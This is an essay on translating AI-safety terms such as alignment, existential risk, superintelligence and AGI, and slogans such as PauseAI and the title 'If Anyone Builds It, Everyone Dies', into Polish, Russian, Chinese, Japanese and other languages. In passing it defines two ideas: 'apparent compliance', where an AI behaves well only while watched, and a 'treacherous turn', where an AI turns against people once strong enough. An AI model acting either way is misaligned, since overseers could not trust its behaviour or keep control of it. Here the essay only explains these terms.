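The English word "alignment" is a metaphor. Yudkowsky, in *AI alignment*, explains it as pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket once they have built it. According to a reader's comment on *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he used to say "friendly AI", but people took "friendly" in its ordinary sense. "Alignment" also has other associations. Another reader thought of car wheels, and a third remembered a manager who claimed to be "totally aligned" with a worried employee. In the game Dungeons & Dragons, a character's alignment is its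 moral outlook, such as lawful or chaotic, good or evil.

English speakers also disagree about what "alignment" covers. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment*, written for an online course, says there is no strict consensus on which terms refer to which ideas. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* distinguishes making an AI's goals match our intentions from a looser sense of alignment, common in discussions of today's chatbots. The looser sense usually means controlling visible behaviour, such as stopping a chatbot from using slurs. A chatbot could avoid slurs and still have goals nobody intended, so a translator has to work out which sense the author means before choosing a word.

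### Four Polish words

Polish speakers have used at least four words for alignment. Anyone warning about AI will soon need a word for misalignment too, and the last column of the table shows what happens then.

| Polish word | Ordinary meaning | Who has used it for AI | The matching word for "misaligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wyrównanie* | Levelling ground, evening out pay, an equaliser in football | A technology website | *niewyrównana*, "uneven" |
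| *dostosowywanie* | Adapting something to a purpose or need | The Polish effective altruism community | *niedostosowana*, "maladjusted" |
| *wychowywanie* | Bringing up a child | A government document | *źle wychowana*, "rude" |
| *zgodność* | Compliance or consistency | Polish Wikipedia | *niezgodna*, "non-compliant" or "incompatible" |

*Wyrównanie* is the literal Polish translation of "alignment", and it probably comes from word processors, where *wyrównanie do lewej* means aligning text to the left. Dataconomy's *Wyrównanie AI* (2025) uses it throughout. The same article translates "power-seeking" with *moc*, the power of an engine, instead of *władza*, power over other people. The article reads like a word-by-word translation from English, so it is weak evidence that Poles find *wyrównanie* natural.

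*Zgodność* is easier to understand, but Poles know it from phrases like *zgodność z prawem* ("compliance with the law"), so a reader might imagine an inspector's certificate. The word does work well in *pozorna zgodność* ("apparent compliance"), which needs hardly any explanation as a term for a behavior that alarms researchers, when an AI behaves well only because it thinks people are watching.

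Members of the Polish effective altruism community argued at length in their online chat about how to translate *alignment* before settling on *dostosowywanie*. The legal paper *Alignment Problem as Cultural and Legal Challenge* (Kasprowicz, 2025) uses a closely related noun, *dostosowanie*, in its Polish title and abstract, where the alignment problem is *problem dostosowania*. Lawyers already know *dostosowanie* as the adaptation of Polish law to European Union law. *Dostosowanie* can describe a finished adaptation, while *dostosowywanie* describes one still in progress, so the community's word better suits a problem that nobody has solved.

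*Dostosowywanie* has drawbacks too. Software menus use the same verb for "customise", so a reader might think of changing a chatbot's voice. Social workers use *niedostosowana* for maladjusted teenagers, which makes the danger from a misaligned superintelligence sound minor. A translator can keep *dostosowywanie* as the name of the field and describe a misaligned AI as "an AI whose goals differ from what people intended".

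A general dictionary does not help much. WordReference's *English-Polish Dictionary* (2025) translates the "alignment" of planets as *ustawienie*, whose plural also means the settings on a phone. It translates bringing something into alignment, in the figurative sense, as *normować*, to standardise. Neither fits an AI system, and none of the four words in the table conveys pointing a rocket. *Dostosowywanie* still seems the best choice, mainly because people who discuss the subject in Polish already use it.

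### Alignment in other languages

Russian writers have not settled on one term for "alignment". Makedonsky (2026), in *Некоторые вопросы перевода научных исследований по экономике искусственного интеллекта* ("Some questions in translating research on the economics of AI"), reports that they usually write either *vyravnivanie* (выравнивание), "levelling", or *soglasovanie* (согласование), "agreement" or "coordination". In Russian offices, *soglasovanie* also means getting everyone's approval for a document.

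Makedonsky finds *vyravnivanie* inadequate because it hides what economists call a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may not do what the owner wants. Makedonsky suggests *tselevoe soglasovanie* (целевое согласование), roughly "agreement of goals", or *soglasovanie stimulov* (согласование стимулов), "agreement of incentives". The first is an improvement because it names the things that have to agree. The second suits economists, but it suggests that the AI has interests of its own that people must reward, when part of the worry is that training may give it the wrong goals to begin with.

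Philosophers have also had trouble with the literal translation, *vyravnivanie*. Snetkov (2025) uses it throughout *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта* ("Metaethical foundations of AI alignment"), but puts the adjective for an "aligned" system in quotation marks, as if it were not quite normal Russian. He also uses *soglasovanie* for reconciling people's conflicting moral intuitions. A translator who used *soglasovanie* for AI alignment too would need extra words to distinguish the two tasks. Muminova (2024) avoids the choice in *The Alignment Problem*, an abstract for a conference at Moscow State University, by leaving the phrase in English in an otherwise Russian title.

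Chinese specialists have largely settled on *duiqi* (对齐), "lining up", a term also found in word processors. It appears in the title of a 2024 survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, *对齐的理论、技术与评估* ("Theories, techniques and evaluation of AI alignment"). It easily forms an opposite, *bu duiqi* (不对齐), "not aligned". A translator has little reason to replace it, but should know what else readers associate with it.

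One association of *duiqi* ("alignment") is with office jargon. Yi's *The Dilemma of Corporate Jargon*, published in English by China Narrative (2021), describes how Chinese internet companies use the word to mean making sure that colleagues have the same information. "Let's get aligned" is a stock phrase. When a boss asked the team to "align the water level", meaning to share data, a new employee thought it was about the water in their cups. To people who have sat through meetings like these, AI *duiqi* may sound like something managers say, much as "alignment" does in English.

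Translators must also choose between *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐) and *jiazhiguan duiqi* (价值观对齐) for "value alignment". In *企业人工智能价值对齐* ("Value alignment of enterprise AI"), Wang Yanfei, Zhang and Zhu (2026) complain that researchers use both. *Jiazhi* can mean economic worth as well as moral value. *Jiazhiguan* means what a person or society believes in, and it is the word used in "core socialist values", the official list of values that Chinese developers must not violate. *Jiazhiguan duiqi* is therefore more precise about morality, but it is also closer to the language of censorship.

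The shorter term, *jiazhi duiqi* (value alignment), also has a different meaning in business. Wang Yanfei and colleagues define value alignment in a company as coordinating an AI system with the demands of everyone affected and the organisation's rules to achieve the company's strategic goals. The effects they review include employees' anxiety and whether staff hide knowledge from one another. A Chinese reader who searches for the term after reading a warning about extinction may therefore find advice for human resources departments.

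Another Chinese critic, Wang Huanchao, a researcher at the technology company Tencent, rejects the concept itself. Wang's essay *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept* calls alignment "an engineering verb" because it assumes a fixed target that engineers can approach. Wang prefers "deliberation", since people disagree about values and no company can speak for all of them. This is a fair objection to "aligned with human values", but it has less force against making a system stop when its operator tells it to. A translator can avoid much of the argument by writing about what people intend and using "human values" only where the original author means that.

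Japanese writers often borrow the English noun as *araimento* (アライメント), which drivers know from wheel alignment. The loanword is less convenient as an adjective. A version of Japanese Wikipedia's *AIアライメント* uses it in the title but describes an aligned system with the native *seigō shita* (整合した), "consistent" or "fitting together". The two words look unrelated, so readers may not realize they express the same idea unless the writer connects them.

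Indonesian Wikipedia titles its article with an older name for the subject, the AI control problem, but in the text it translates alignment as *penyelarasan*, from *selaras*, "in harmony" or "in tune". A language model translating into Malay, a closely related language, used the more literal *penjajaran*, from a word for a row. *Penyelarasan* sounds more natural for goals, but harmony is a soothing idea, and the word does not make clear whether the machine adapts to people or people to the machine.

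Dutch and German specialists often keep "alignment" in English. The obvious Dutch word, *uitlijning*, is used for aligning a car's wheels. German has a better candidate in *Ausrichtung*, which people use for pointing a satellite dish, so it preserves Yudkowsky's metaphor. But it can also mean a party's political orientation or the hosting of an event. German translators must also avoid *Gleichschaltung*, literally "switching to the same circuit", the Nazi term for forcing every institution into line. Using the English word avoids these associations, but it is unfamiliar, so specialists have to explain it.

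### Existential risk

"Existential risk" covers both extinction and a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so a word meaning only "extinction" leaves out the second. A cognate of "existential" may keep both meanings but have other associations for readers.

An early candidate for translating "existential risk" into Chinese was *shengcun weiji* (生存危机), "survival crisis". It differs by one character from *shenghua weiji* (生化危机), "biochemical crisis", the Chinese title of the zombie video game series *Resident Evil*. The resemblance is a problem when speaking to government officials, who may think of zombies. The term now common, *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), "survival risk", mostly removes the resemblance by replacing "crisis" with "risk". It is also more accurate, because "crisis" implies something that has already begun.

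A more literal translation would use *cunzai* (存在), the word for existence, but *cunzai fengxian* (存在风险) is ordinary Chinese for "there are risks". The claim that AI poses an existential threat would read as the uncontroversial claim that AI has some risks.

Ji and colleagues use *miejue fengxian* (灭绝风险), "extinction risk", when they quote the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI and extinction. The term is accurate there because the English statement also says "extinction", but it would be too narrow in a text about permanent dictatorship. China's AI safety framework refers to threats to humanity's "survival and development", which is close to the full definition of existential risk, but "development" usually makes Chinese readers think of economic growth.

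In French and Spanish, "existential" can recall existentialist philosophy, since a *crise existentielle* or *crisis existencial* is a crisis about the meaning of life. English has the same phrase, so the problem is not unique to translation. All three languages also use the word politically, as when a politician calls a war an existential threat to a country. A translator can bring out this second meaning by adding who is at risk, as in *une menace existentielle pour l'humanité* ("an existential threat to humanity"), since *risque existentiel* alone is easier to read in the philosophical sense.

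German readers are more likely to associate *existenzielles Risiko* with money, because *Existenz* can mean a person's livelihood. *Existenzangst* is often the fear of losing that livelihood, and an *Existenzgründer* is someone starting a business. *Existenzielles Risiko* could therefore describe a bakery's risk of bankruptcy. "A risk to the survival of humanity" prevents the misunderstanding, though like the Chinese "survival risk" it needs a further sentence on permanent collapse. Reader surveys would show how common these associations are, but the ordinary uses are reason enough to add "humanity".

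The link between "existential" and existentialism is closest in Japanese. *Jitsuzonteki* (実存的), a standard translation of "existential", shares its root with *jitsuzon shugi* (実存主義), "existentialism". The older word *sonbō* (存亡), "survival or ruin", suits a threat to a whole people much better.

Russian writers generally use the cognate *ekzistentsialnye riski* (экзистенциальные риски), sometimes in a broad sense. Snetkov lists AI's manipulation of people's minds among the much-discussed "so-called" existential risks, along with the technological singularity (runaway progress beyond human control) and humans becoming obsolete as a species. Manipulation could contribute to a permanent catastrophe, but the word could also describe a chatbot persuading someone to buy a car. An advocate who means the end of humanity should say so in Russian at the first mention.

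### Superintelligence

"Superintelligence" is easier to translate because many European languages have a nearly identical word, such as German *Superintelligenz* or Polish *superinteligencja*. *Super* on its own means "great!" in both languages, so the word may sound slightly cheerful, but few readers will misunderstand it.

Writing in Russian, Snetkov refers to superintelligence with both *sverkhrazumny* (сверхразумный), from a native word for mind or reason, and the borrowed *superintellekt* (суперинтеллект). The first may suggest a conscious mind, while the second is closer to the Russian for "artificial intelligence". Snetkov also equates "strong AI" with general intelligence in one passage and with superintelligence in another. Anyone translating a warning needs to distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, because they call for different arguments.

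Wang Huanchao argues that "superintelligence" is a dramatic word that distracts from problems people can already observe, and would remove it from public debate. Zilan Qian, who published the English version of Wang's essay, also dislikes vague terms but doubts that governments should wait for concrete evidence of harm when AI is developing so fast. A translator can address Wang's criticism by adding a description of what the system would be able to do, but still has to keep the word when translating a petition against superintelligence.

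### A name that had to be reconsidered

A literal translation can be correct and still fail, as the first Chinese name for effective altruism did. *Youxiao litazhuyi* (有效利他主义) translates each part of the English, but it suggested self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome.

The last problem is that *zhuyi* (主义), the Chinese equivalent of "-ism", makes the name sound ideological, because it also ends the words for socialism and Marxism. English speakers hardly notice the "-ism" in "altruism", and *altruismo efficace* doesn't sound political in Italian. Dropping *zhuyi* would leave *youxiao lita*, "effectively benefiting others", which sounds less ideological but keeps *lita*, the word that suggested sacrifice. A name built on "doing good" could avoid both problems, though it might make people think only of charity.

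It is unclear whether any single name has replaced the first one. This is a problem because people who learned different names will search for different things. MacAskill (2014) writes in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that even choosing the English name took "a painfully long amount of time". After spending that long on the English name, a founder would be unwise to accept the first Chinese translation in a dictionary.

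### Borrow, translate, reuse or describe

A translator who needs a term can borrow the English word, translate it literally, reuse an older local word or describe the idea.

| Option | Example | Accuracy | Ease of understanding | Searching | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow | German *Alignment* | High for readers who know the English term | Low without an explanation | Finds specialist work, much of it in English | Technical and foreign |
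| Translate literally | Polish *wyrównanie* | Depends on whether the metaphor exists in the language | Looks easy but can mislead | Poor until specialists adopt the word | Usually neutral |
| Reuse a local word | Polish *wychowywanie* | Often adds a claim the original lacks | High | Finds mostly unrelated pages | Warm, vivid or moralising |
| Describe | "Making AI pursue the goals people intend" | High if the writer understands the idea | High | Poor unless the term appears too | Plain but long |

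The Japanese edition of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, contains nearly all of these terms. *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* lists the edition's vocabulary to help people find Japanese discussions of the subject. "Intelligence explosion" is translated literally as *chinō bakuhatsu* (知能爆発), which works well. "Mindcrime" is the English word written in Japanese letters, so a reader who doesn't know English learns nothing from it. "Fast takeoff" keeps "fast" in English and translates "takeoff" into Japanese.

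A "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns against people because it has become strong enough. The Japanese edition translates the term as *menjū fukuhai* (面従腹背), an idiom for obeying someone to their face while disobeying in private. Any educated Japanese reader will understand the pretence, but the idiom describes a continuing attitude, so it does not convey that the turn is sudden. Searching for it also brings up pages unrelated to AI.

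Some of the translated terms are also misleading. "Differential technological development" means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The Japanese version translates "differential" literally as *sabetsuteki* (差別的), which usually means "discriminatory", as in racial discrimination. The Japanese term for "infrastructure profusion", an AI's conversion of everything it can reach into equipment, contains *kanryū* (灌流), the medical term for pumping fluid through an organ. The translator apparently read "profusion" as "perfusion". Anyone who copied the list into a glossary without checking it would reproduce both problems.

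Borrowed words can mislead too, if readers connect them with a similar word they know. Makedonsky thinks Russians take the *generativny* in "generative AI" to mean "creative", when the English term originally referred to a statistical method. He also thinks borrowed slang such as "prompt" makes newcomers learn a vocabulary before they can learn the subject. Russians write "prompt-engineering" in Cyrillic, while Spanish speakers can write *ingeniería de instrucciones*, "engineering of instructions".

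Combining two options usually works better than choosing one. As with "safety", a technical article can give the specialists' term with a description, while a speech or leaflet can use the description alone. Older local words work best as comparisons. For example, a Japanese writer could explain a treacherous turn and then add that it begins with *menjū fukuhai*.

### What a glossary does

A shared glossary records one translation for each term, which helps different translators, or one translator working on different days, use the same word. If a text uses both *dostosowywanie* and *zgodność*, two possible Polish translations of "alignment", readers may think they are separate problems.

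Machine translation systems need this help as well, because even a perfect translator can't determine on its own which of two acceptable words a group has adopted. In *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024) used three systems to translate AI terms into Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian. In most of these languages, all three systems produced the same translation for only about 15% of the terms. The researchers counted only exact matches, so some of the differences were probably harmless, and the systems are now old.

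Liu and colleagues then built a glossary of about 5,000 terms. They collected ten human translations of each term in each language, added one from Google, and had a language model pick the best. Human judges preferred the model's choice to the most popular translation more often than the reverse (30% to 13% in Russian), but most often they thought both were good.

The researchers also compared ways of applying the glossary to a finished machine translation. Giving a language model the approved terms and asking it to revise the text consistently improved the results. Simply swapping words is riskier in a language like Polish or Russian, where a noun's ending changes with its role in the sentence.

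Someone also has to settle disputes. At CSET this is Ben Murphy, who alone creates its Chinese–English glossary and has the final say on it. This makes decisions quick and consistent, and he adds entries several times a week. The *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* gives each term's translation, any alternatives and notes, the pronunciation and the date of the last change. The entry for AI *duiqi* gives "AI alignment" without a note. That is enough for an experienced translator, but a beginner wouldn't learn from it that *duiqi* is also office jargon.

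Diplomats need both sides to agree, which takes longer. The US National Academies and a group of Chinese scientists are preparing a two-way glossary of cybersecurity terms, modelled on a 2008 glossary of nuclear security terms. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, exchanged 20 terms in Munich in February 2025. Each side then wrote its own definition of nine of them. Having two definitions won't give a translator a single answer, but it reveals disagreements that one agreed word would hide.

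A campaign group needs something simpler, with more guidance on use than Murphy's entries have. Its definition should cover goals as well as behaviour. The University of Edinburgh's *BSL AI Glossary*, made for users of British Sign Language, describes alignment as keeping a system's "behaviour and outputs" consistent with human goals, values and safety requirements. This is clear, and it sensibly adds that no system can be free of risk, but it leaves out a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons. A Polish entry could look like this:

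| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| English term | alignment (of an AI system) |
| Meaning here | Making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend |
| Polish term | *dostosowywanie AI* |
| At first mention | *dostosowywanie AI (ang. alignment), czyli dbanie o to, by system dążył do celów, które ludzie chcieli mu wyznaczyć* ("that is, making sure the system pursues the goals people meant to give it") |
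| "Misaligned AI" | *AI, której cele rozmijają się z zamiarami ludzi* ("AI whose goals diverge from people's intentions") |
| Avoid | *wyrównanie* (levelling), *wychowywanie* (upbringing), *niedostosowana* (maladjusted) |
| Other words to list for searches | *problem dostosowania*, *zgodność*, *wyrównanie AI*, alignment |
| In leaflets and speeches | Leave out the term and use the description |
| Check the original | If the author only means that a chatbot avoids offensive answers, translate that instead |
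| Record | Who decided, the date, the reason and the date of the next review |

Recording the reason lets the group answer in a minute when someone eventually proposes *wyrównanie* again, instead of repeating the whole debate. The review date lets the group reconsider its choice if usage shifts. If Polish journalists all start writing *zgodność*, the group should probably change its entry, because a slightly better word is of little use if nobody searches for it.

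## Slogans, book titles and acronyms

A glossary is little help in translating a slogan. The translation can use the approved term for every word and still be ineffective, because a slogan also depends on rhythm, bluntness and what it leaves unexplained. A wrong impression from a book's title is harder to correct than one from a paragraph in an essay, because many people see the title and never open the book.

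### How the English title works

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is six words long. "Anyone" and "everyone" echo each other, and the second half is shorter than the first and ends on the harshest word. The verbs are in the present tense, as in "if you heat ice, it melts", so the title sounds more like a rule than a forecast. Nothing in the title identifies "it", so someone browsing in a bookshop has to look at the subtitle.

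"Anyone" matters most to the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the result would be the same whoever built superintelligence first. English speakers can miss this too. In acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Uebermenschliche KI wuerde uns alle toeten* (2025), the German transcript of an interview, the interviewer calls the book "If they build it, everyone dies" and Soares corrects him. "They" would imply that particular companies are to blame and that a more careful one might build it safely.

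The title is deliberately blunt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the authors' institute thinks people are sick of messages softened by focus groups and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. Tests of extinction messages give that view mixed support, but softening the title in translation would still undo the authors' choice.

It is less clear how literally Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to take the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the title isn't meant to convey complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares made a similar comparison to a bus heading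 for a cliff. He said a tree might catch the bus, but it makes sense to stop before debating the odds.

Reviewers writing in English have missed this. Publishers Weekly describes the authors as certain that everyone will die if anyone develops superintelligence, and Williams (2026), in *Book review*, calls the title hyperbolic. So some readers will misjudge the authors' confidence no matter how good the translation is.

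The American edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is subtitled "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", while the British edition has "The Case Against Superintelligent AI". An early British listing had "The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI". The American subtitle repeats the threat in the title, but the final British one presents the book as an argument and doesn't mention death. "Would" is important in the American version because the killing depends on somebody building the system. Publishers Weekly printed it as "Will", which is also one of the most common errors in translation.

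### The title in other languages

The Spanish and Japanese titles in the table come from the publishers Destino and Hayakawa. The Russian title comes from a published excerpt and the Portuguese one from Exame. Droemer, the German publisher, kept the English title, so the German wording is a press translation. The Chinese wording comes from an essay by Ma Siwei (马四维) and may not be the title of any published edition.

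| Language | Title | Close English version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* | If someone creates it, we will all die | Future tense; includes the reader |
| Portuguese | *Se alguém construir, todos morrem* | If someone builds, everyone dies | Loses "it"; otherwise very close |
| Russian | *Если кто-то его создаст — все погибнут* | If someone creates it, everyone will perish | Future tense; implies a violent death |
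| Japanese | 超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する | Build superintelligent AI and humanity goes extinct | Loses "anyone" and "everyone"; sounds scientific |
| German (press) | *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle* | If (or when) someone builds it, everyone dies | "If" becomes ambiguous; ends on "everyone" |
| Chinese (essay) | 建成即灭绝 | Completion means extinction | Loses "if" and all the people; sounds immediate |

The Spanish "todos moriremos" ("we will all die") is more personal than "everyone dies". The reviewer in El Español's *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026) thought the book worked more as a warning than a prediction, and that its alarming title was meant to provoke debate and action. This is roughly what the authors hoped for, though one reviewer can't show how most Spanish readers take it.

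Destino put gentler text around the title. Its press sheet for *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2026) lists no subtitle, only a line calling for a brake on the race to superintelligence. The description calls for action now so that AI will be "an ally, not a threat". The sheet also quotes Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, who thinks the authors are wrong to predict extinction but right about the challenge. His quote shows sceptical buyers that the book may be worth reading anyway.

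The Portuguese title keeps the present tense and most of the rhythm. Soares told Exame that any optimism he has lies in the title's first word, "if", since nobody has to build superintelligence. His remark works in Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, where the title also begins with "if". The Japanese title begins with "superintelligent AI", and "if" is a verb ending in the middle, so a translator of the interview would have to rewrite the remark.

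**Russian.** *Pogibnut* (погибнут) describes people who perish in wars and accidents. The ordinary verb for dying, *umrut*, would be more literal but weaker, because everyone dies eventually. *Kto-to* is closer to "someone" than to "anyone", which slightly weakens the point that it doesn't matter who builds the system.

The Russian subtitle is "Why superhuman AI will destroy us all", with "will" where the American subtitle has "would". A Russian conditional might suggest that the writer didn't expect this to happen, so the future tense may be the better of two imperfect choices. The news article that carried the excerpt went much further and removed the "if". Its headline, *Искусственный сверхинтеллект уничтожит человечество, это только вопрос времени* (2026), means "Artificial superintelligence will destroy humanity, it's only a matter of time".

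**Japanese.** Hayakawa's title reads like a biologist's statement about a species. Blunter wording was possible. In *触媒としての人工知能* ("AI as a catalyst", 2026), the columnist yomoyomo uses 全員が死ぬ ("everyone dies") to translate what Yudkowsky told the American senator Bernie Sanders would happen to people. But Hayakawa's title is clearer than the English because it names the technology and needs no subtitle. It is also memorable enough for yomoyomo to joke about it in the rest of the headline, by asking whether humanity might go extinct *before* building the technology.

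**German.** *Wenn* can mean "if" or "when", so the German press version could suggest that somebody is bound to build superintelligence. *Falls* means only "if", but it is more formal and would weaken the slogan. *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, sums up the book's claim in its first paragraph as *Kein Wenn, kein Aber* ("no ifs, no buts").

Droemer avoided the problem by keeping the English title, which also helps Germans who have already heard of the bestseller. The German book description opens with the question "Will we survive superintelligence?", which is much more open than the title suggests. Linß (2026) still writes in *Maschine gegen Mensch* that, if we believe the authors, the takeover will happen "with certainty". The caption to her review also misquotes the title as "everybody dies", so readers may see the wrong wording even when a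 title isn't translated.

**Chinese.** The five-character title makes a good slogan, as compressed as a proverb. But *ji* (即) suggests that extinction follows at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when an AI would turn against people. Ma thinks the title is shocking but not a marketing trick, and compares the book to a fire alarm, which warns people to take a fire seriously but doesn't mean the whole building will burn down.

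The Spanish and German publishers don't explain in their descriptions how they chose their titles. On wording alone, the Portuguese version is the closest to the English, and the Japanese one is the easiest to understand without background knowledge.

### One sentence about extinction

In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The table shows the English alongside press translations from El Español and the Russian article on the book.

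| English | Spanish, with close meaning | Russian, with close meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | *mitigar*: mitigating | *snizhenie*: reducing |
| "the risk of extinction" | *el riesgo de extinción*: the same | *riska vymiraniya chelovechestva*: the risk of humanity dying out |
| "from AI" | *causado por la IA*: caused by AI | *iz-za iskusstvennogo intellekta*: because of artificial intelligence |
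| "should be" | *debería ser*: the same | *dolzhno stat*: should (or must) become |
| "a global priority" | *una prioridad global*: the same | *globalnym prioritetom*: the same |
| "alongside" | *al igual que*: just like | *naravne s*: on a par with |
| "other societal-scale risks" | *otros riesgos a escala social*: other risks on a social scale | *drugimi ugrozami globalnogo masshtaba*: other threats of global scale |
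| "such as pandemics and nuclear war" | *como las pandemias y la guerra nuclear*: the same | *pandemiyami, yadernoi voinoi*: pandemics, nuclear war (placed before "other threats") |

Most of these changes are harmless. Adding "humanity" in Russian only states what the English implies. *Social* is a little vague in Spanish, where it often refers to welfare or inequality, but "societal-scale" isn't very natural in English either.

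The English word "alongside" puts AI on the same list as nuclear war without ranking them, while the Russian gives them equal rank. Someone who thought AI was a serious danger but a smaller one than nuclear war could sign the English sentence and object to the Russian. The Russian phrase for "should become" also implies that reducing the risk is not yet a priority, which was probably true in 2023 but isn't in the original.

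Both articles also distort how the statement relates to the book. El Español presents it as the book's emphatic conclusion, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was a severe understatement when they signed it. The Russian article reports that they now believe they underestimated the problem at the time. This suggests they had misjudged the danger, when they were objecting to the statement's wording.

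### Is a pause a short break?

The name PauseAI is a command in English. Most people know the word "pause" from the button on video players, which they usually press when they expect to resume soon. The pause that PauseAI proposes has no set end date. It would last until binding international safety standards exist, which could take many years, and people can't tell this from the name.

In French, *pause* is normally a noun, as in *pause café* (coffee break), so the French group's name, Pause IA, reads less like an order than the English name. German *Pause* is also the word for a break between school lessons, so *KI-Pause* might suggest a short break from using AI. Spanish *pausa* works better because it can be a noun or a command. The usual Japanese term, *ichiji teishi* (一時停止, "temporary stop"), is used for both the pause button and the stop drivers must make at a stop sign.

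Press reports differ in how they word the demand in another 2023 text, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. El Informador's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) uses *pausar durante un tiempo*, "pause for a while", which is vaguer than six months. Sokovikova (2023), in *Уничтожит ли нас искусственный интеллект* ("Will artificial intelligence destroy us"), uses *priostanovit* (приостановить), "suspend", which sounds more official but still means a temporary stop.

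El Informador also reports that both Yudkowsky and Soares signed the letter. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and Sokovikova quotes his reason, that it understated the danger and asked for too little. The newspaper may have confused the letter with the one-sentence statement, which both men signed.

Yudkowsky has argued that a pause isn't enough, and translating this requires two clearly different words. In Chinese, Ma uses *zanting* (暂停), which includes a character meaning "temporary", and *tingdiao* (停掉), to stop something completely. In Japanese, yomoyomo describes the same position as the view that merely stopping (*tomeru*, 止める) AI development is not enough and that people must shut down all AI. When "pause" is translated as "stop", the stronger demand has to sound more extreme. Readers could conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares want to switch off every chatbot, although Soares told El Informador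 that he is not asking anyone to close ChatGPT or give up self-driving cars.

A legal word such as French *moratoire* or Russian *moratorii* (мораторий) avoids suggesting a coffee break, but it sounds stiff on a placard. A national group can keep PauseAI's name, which people may already recognise, and put the condition below it, for example "Stop building more powerful AI until binding safety rules exist". The shorter "Ban AI" would be a different demand.

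### An acronym that works in French

The essay *Keep the Future Human* changes the "artificial" in AGI to "autonomous" and defines AGI as a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so the letters help readers remember all three properties. Autonomy here means acting independently, generality means handling a broad range of tasks, and intelligence means skill at mental tasks.

In Claude Sonnet 4's trial translations of the essay, the wordplay survived in French but broke in Dutch and Polish.

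| English | French | Dutch | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | *Autonomie* | *Autonomie* | *Autonomia* |
| Generality | *Généralité* | *Algemene toepasbaarheid* | *Ogólność* |
| Intelligence | *Intelligence* | *Intelligentie* | *Inteligencja* |
| **Initials** | A-G-I | A-A-I | A-O-I |

French readers may still know AGI as IAG, short for *intelligence artificielle générale*, and Spanish has the same abbreviation. IAG uses the same letters as AGI, so a translator who prefers it can list intelligence first, then autonomy, then generality. Chinese has no initials to rearrange, so the Mandarin version has the three properties but no visible link to the letters.

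The essay's diagram was even harder to translate. Claude and GPT-4o each made a Dutch version, and both used *Generaliteit* to keep the G. The fluent Dutch speaker running the trial found the word unnatural in this sense, since it usually refers to an army's generals. One diagram also had badly placed labels and the other had spelling mistakes, so the English diagrams stayed in the translation.

### Keep, rebuild or drop

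A translator can keep the English letters and explain them once. In Polish this would be *AGI (od ang. autonomy, generality, intelligence)*, followed by the Polish words. Explaining the joke makes it less fun, but the reader learns an abbreviation that will turn up in other articles. Claude mostly kept AGI for this reason. This approach suits policy texts, and also essays that refer to the letters repeatedly.

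Rebuilding means finding a new device that has the same effect. The Chinese version of the book title replaces the echo of "anyone" and "everyone" with the compactness of five characters. Copying a device mechanically, as with A-O-I, is riskier. A Polish speaker who read the translation thought A-O-I needed some connection to the English acronym, because on its own it is just an unfamiliar abbreviation. A better Polish version might compare the three properties to heat, fuel and oxygen, since a fire needs all three. The comparison is easy to remember and doesn't depend on spelling.

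In a leaflet or a speech, it is often best to drop the letters "AGI" and just say "acts by itself, can do almost anything, and does it well". Yudkowsky and Soares avoid "AGI" in their book even in English because, as yomoyomo notes, people disagree so much about what it means. A translator who drops the letters should check the rest of the text for later references to "the G" or "all three letters", which would no longer make sense.

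## Producing, checking and testing the translation

After settling the terms and the slogan, a translator still has most of the text to translate. Turning it into a finished leaflet or report takes a written brief, a draft, a second reader, interviews with a few members of the audience, sometimes a larger trial, and corrections after release. A small group can do most of this cheaply.

### The brief and the glossary

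A brief describes who will read the text, what they should do afterwards, and what the translator may change. For a Polish leaflet about children and chatbots it might look like this:

- **Readers:** parents of children aged 10 to 16 who have tried a chatbot but don't follow news about AI.
- **Purpose:** to get them to sign a petition for safety tests.
- **Tone:** calm and polite, addressing readers as *Państwo*, a formal "you".
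- **May change:** examples, jokes and the order of paragraphs.
- **Must not change:** numbers, the petition's demands and the stated likelihood of each harm.

A brief helps language models as well as people. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had models translate English into more than 50 languages, with and without a short instruction about audience and purpose. Without the instruction, a model translated "I am glad that you agree" into stiff French with the formal *vous*. When told that it was a sarcastic message between friends, the model used the informal *tu* and more conversational French.

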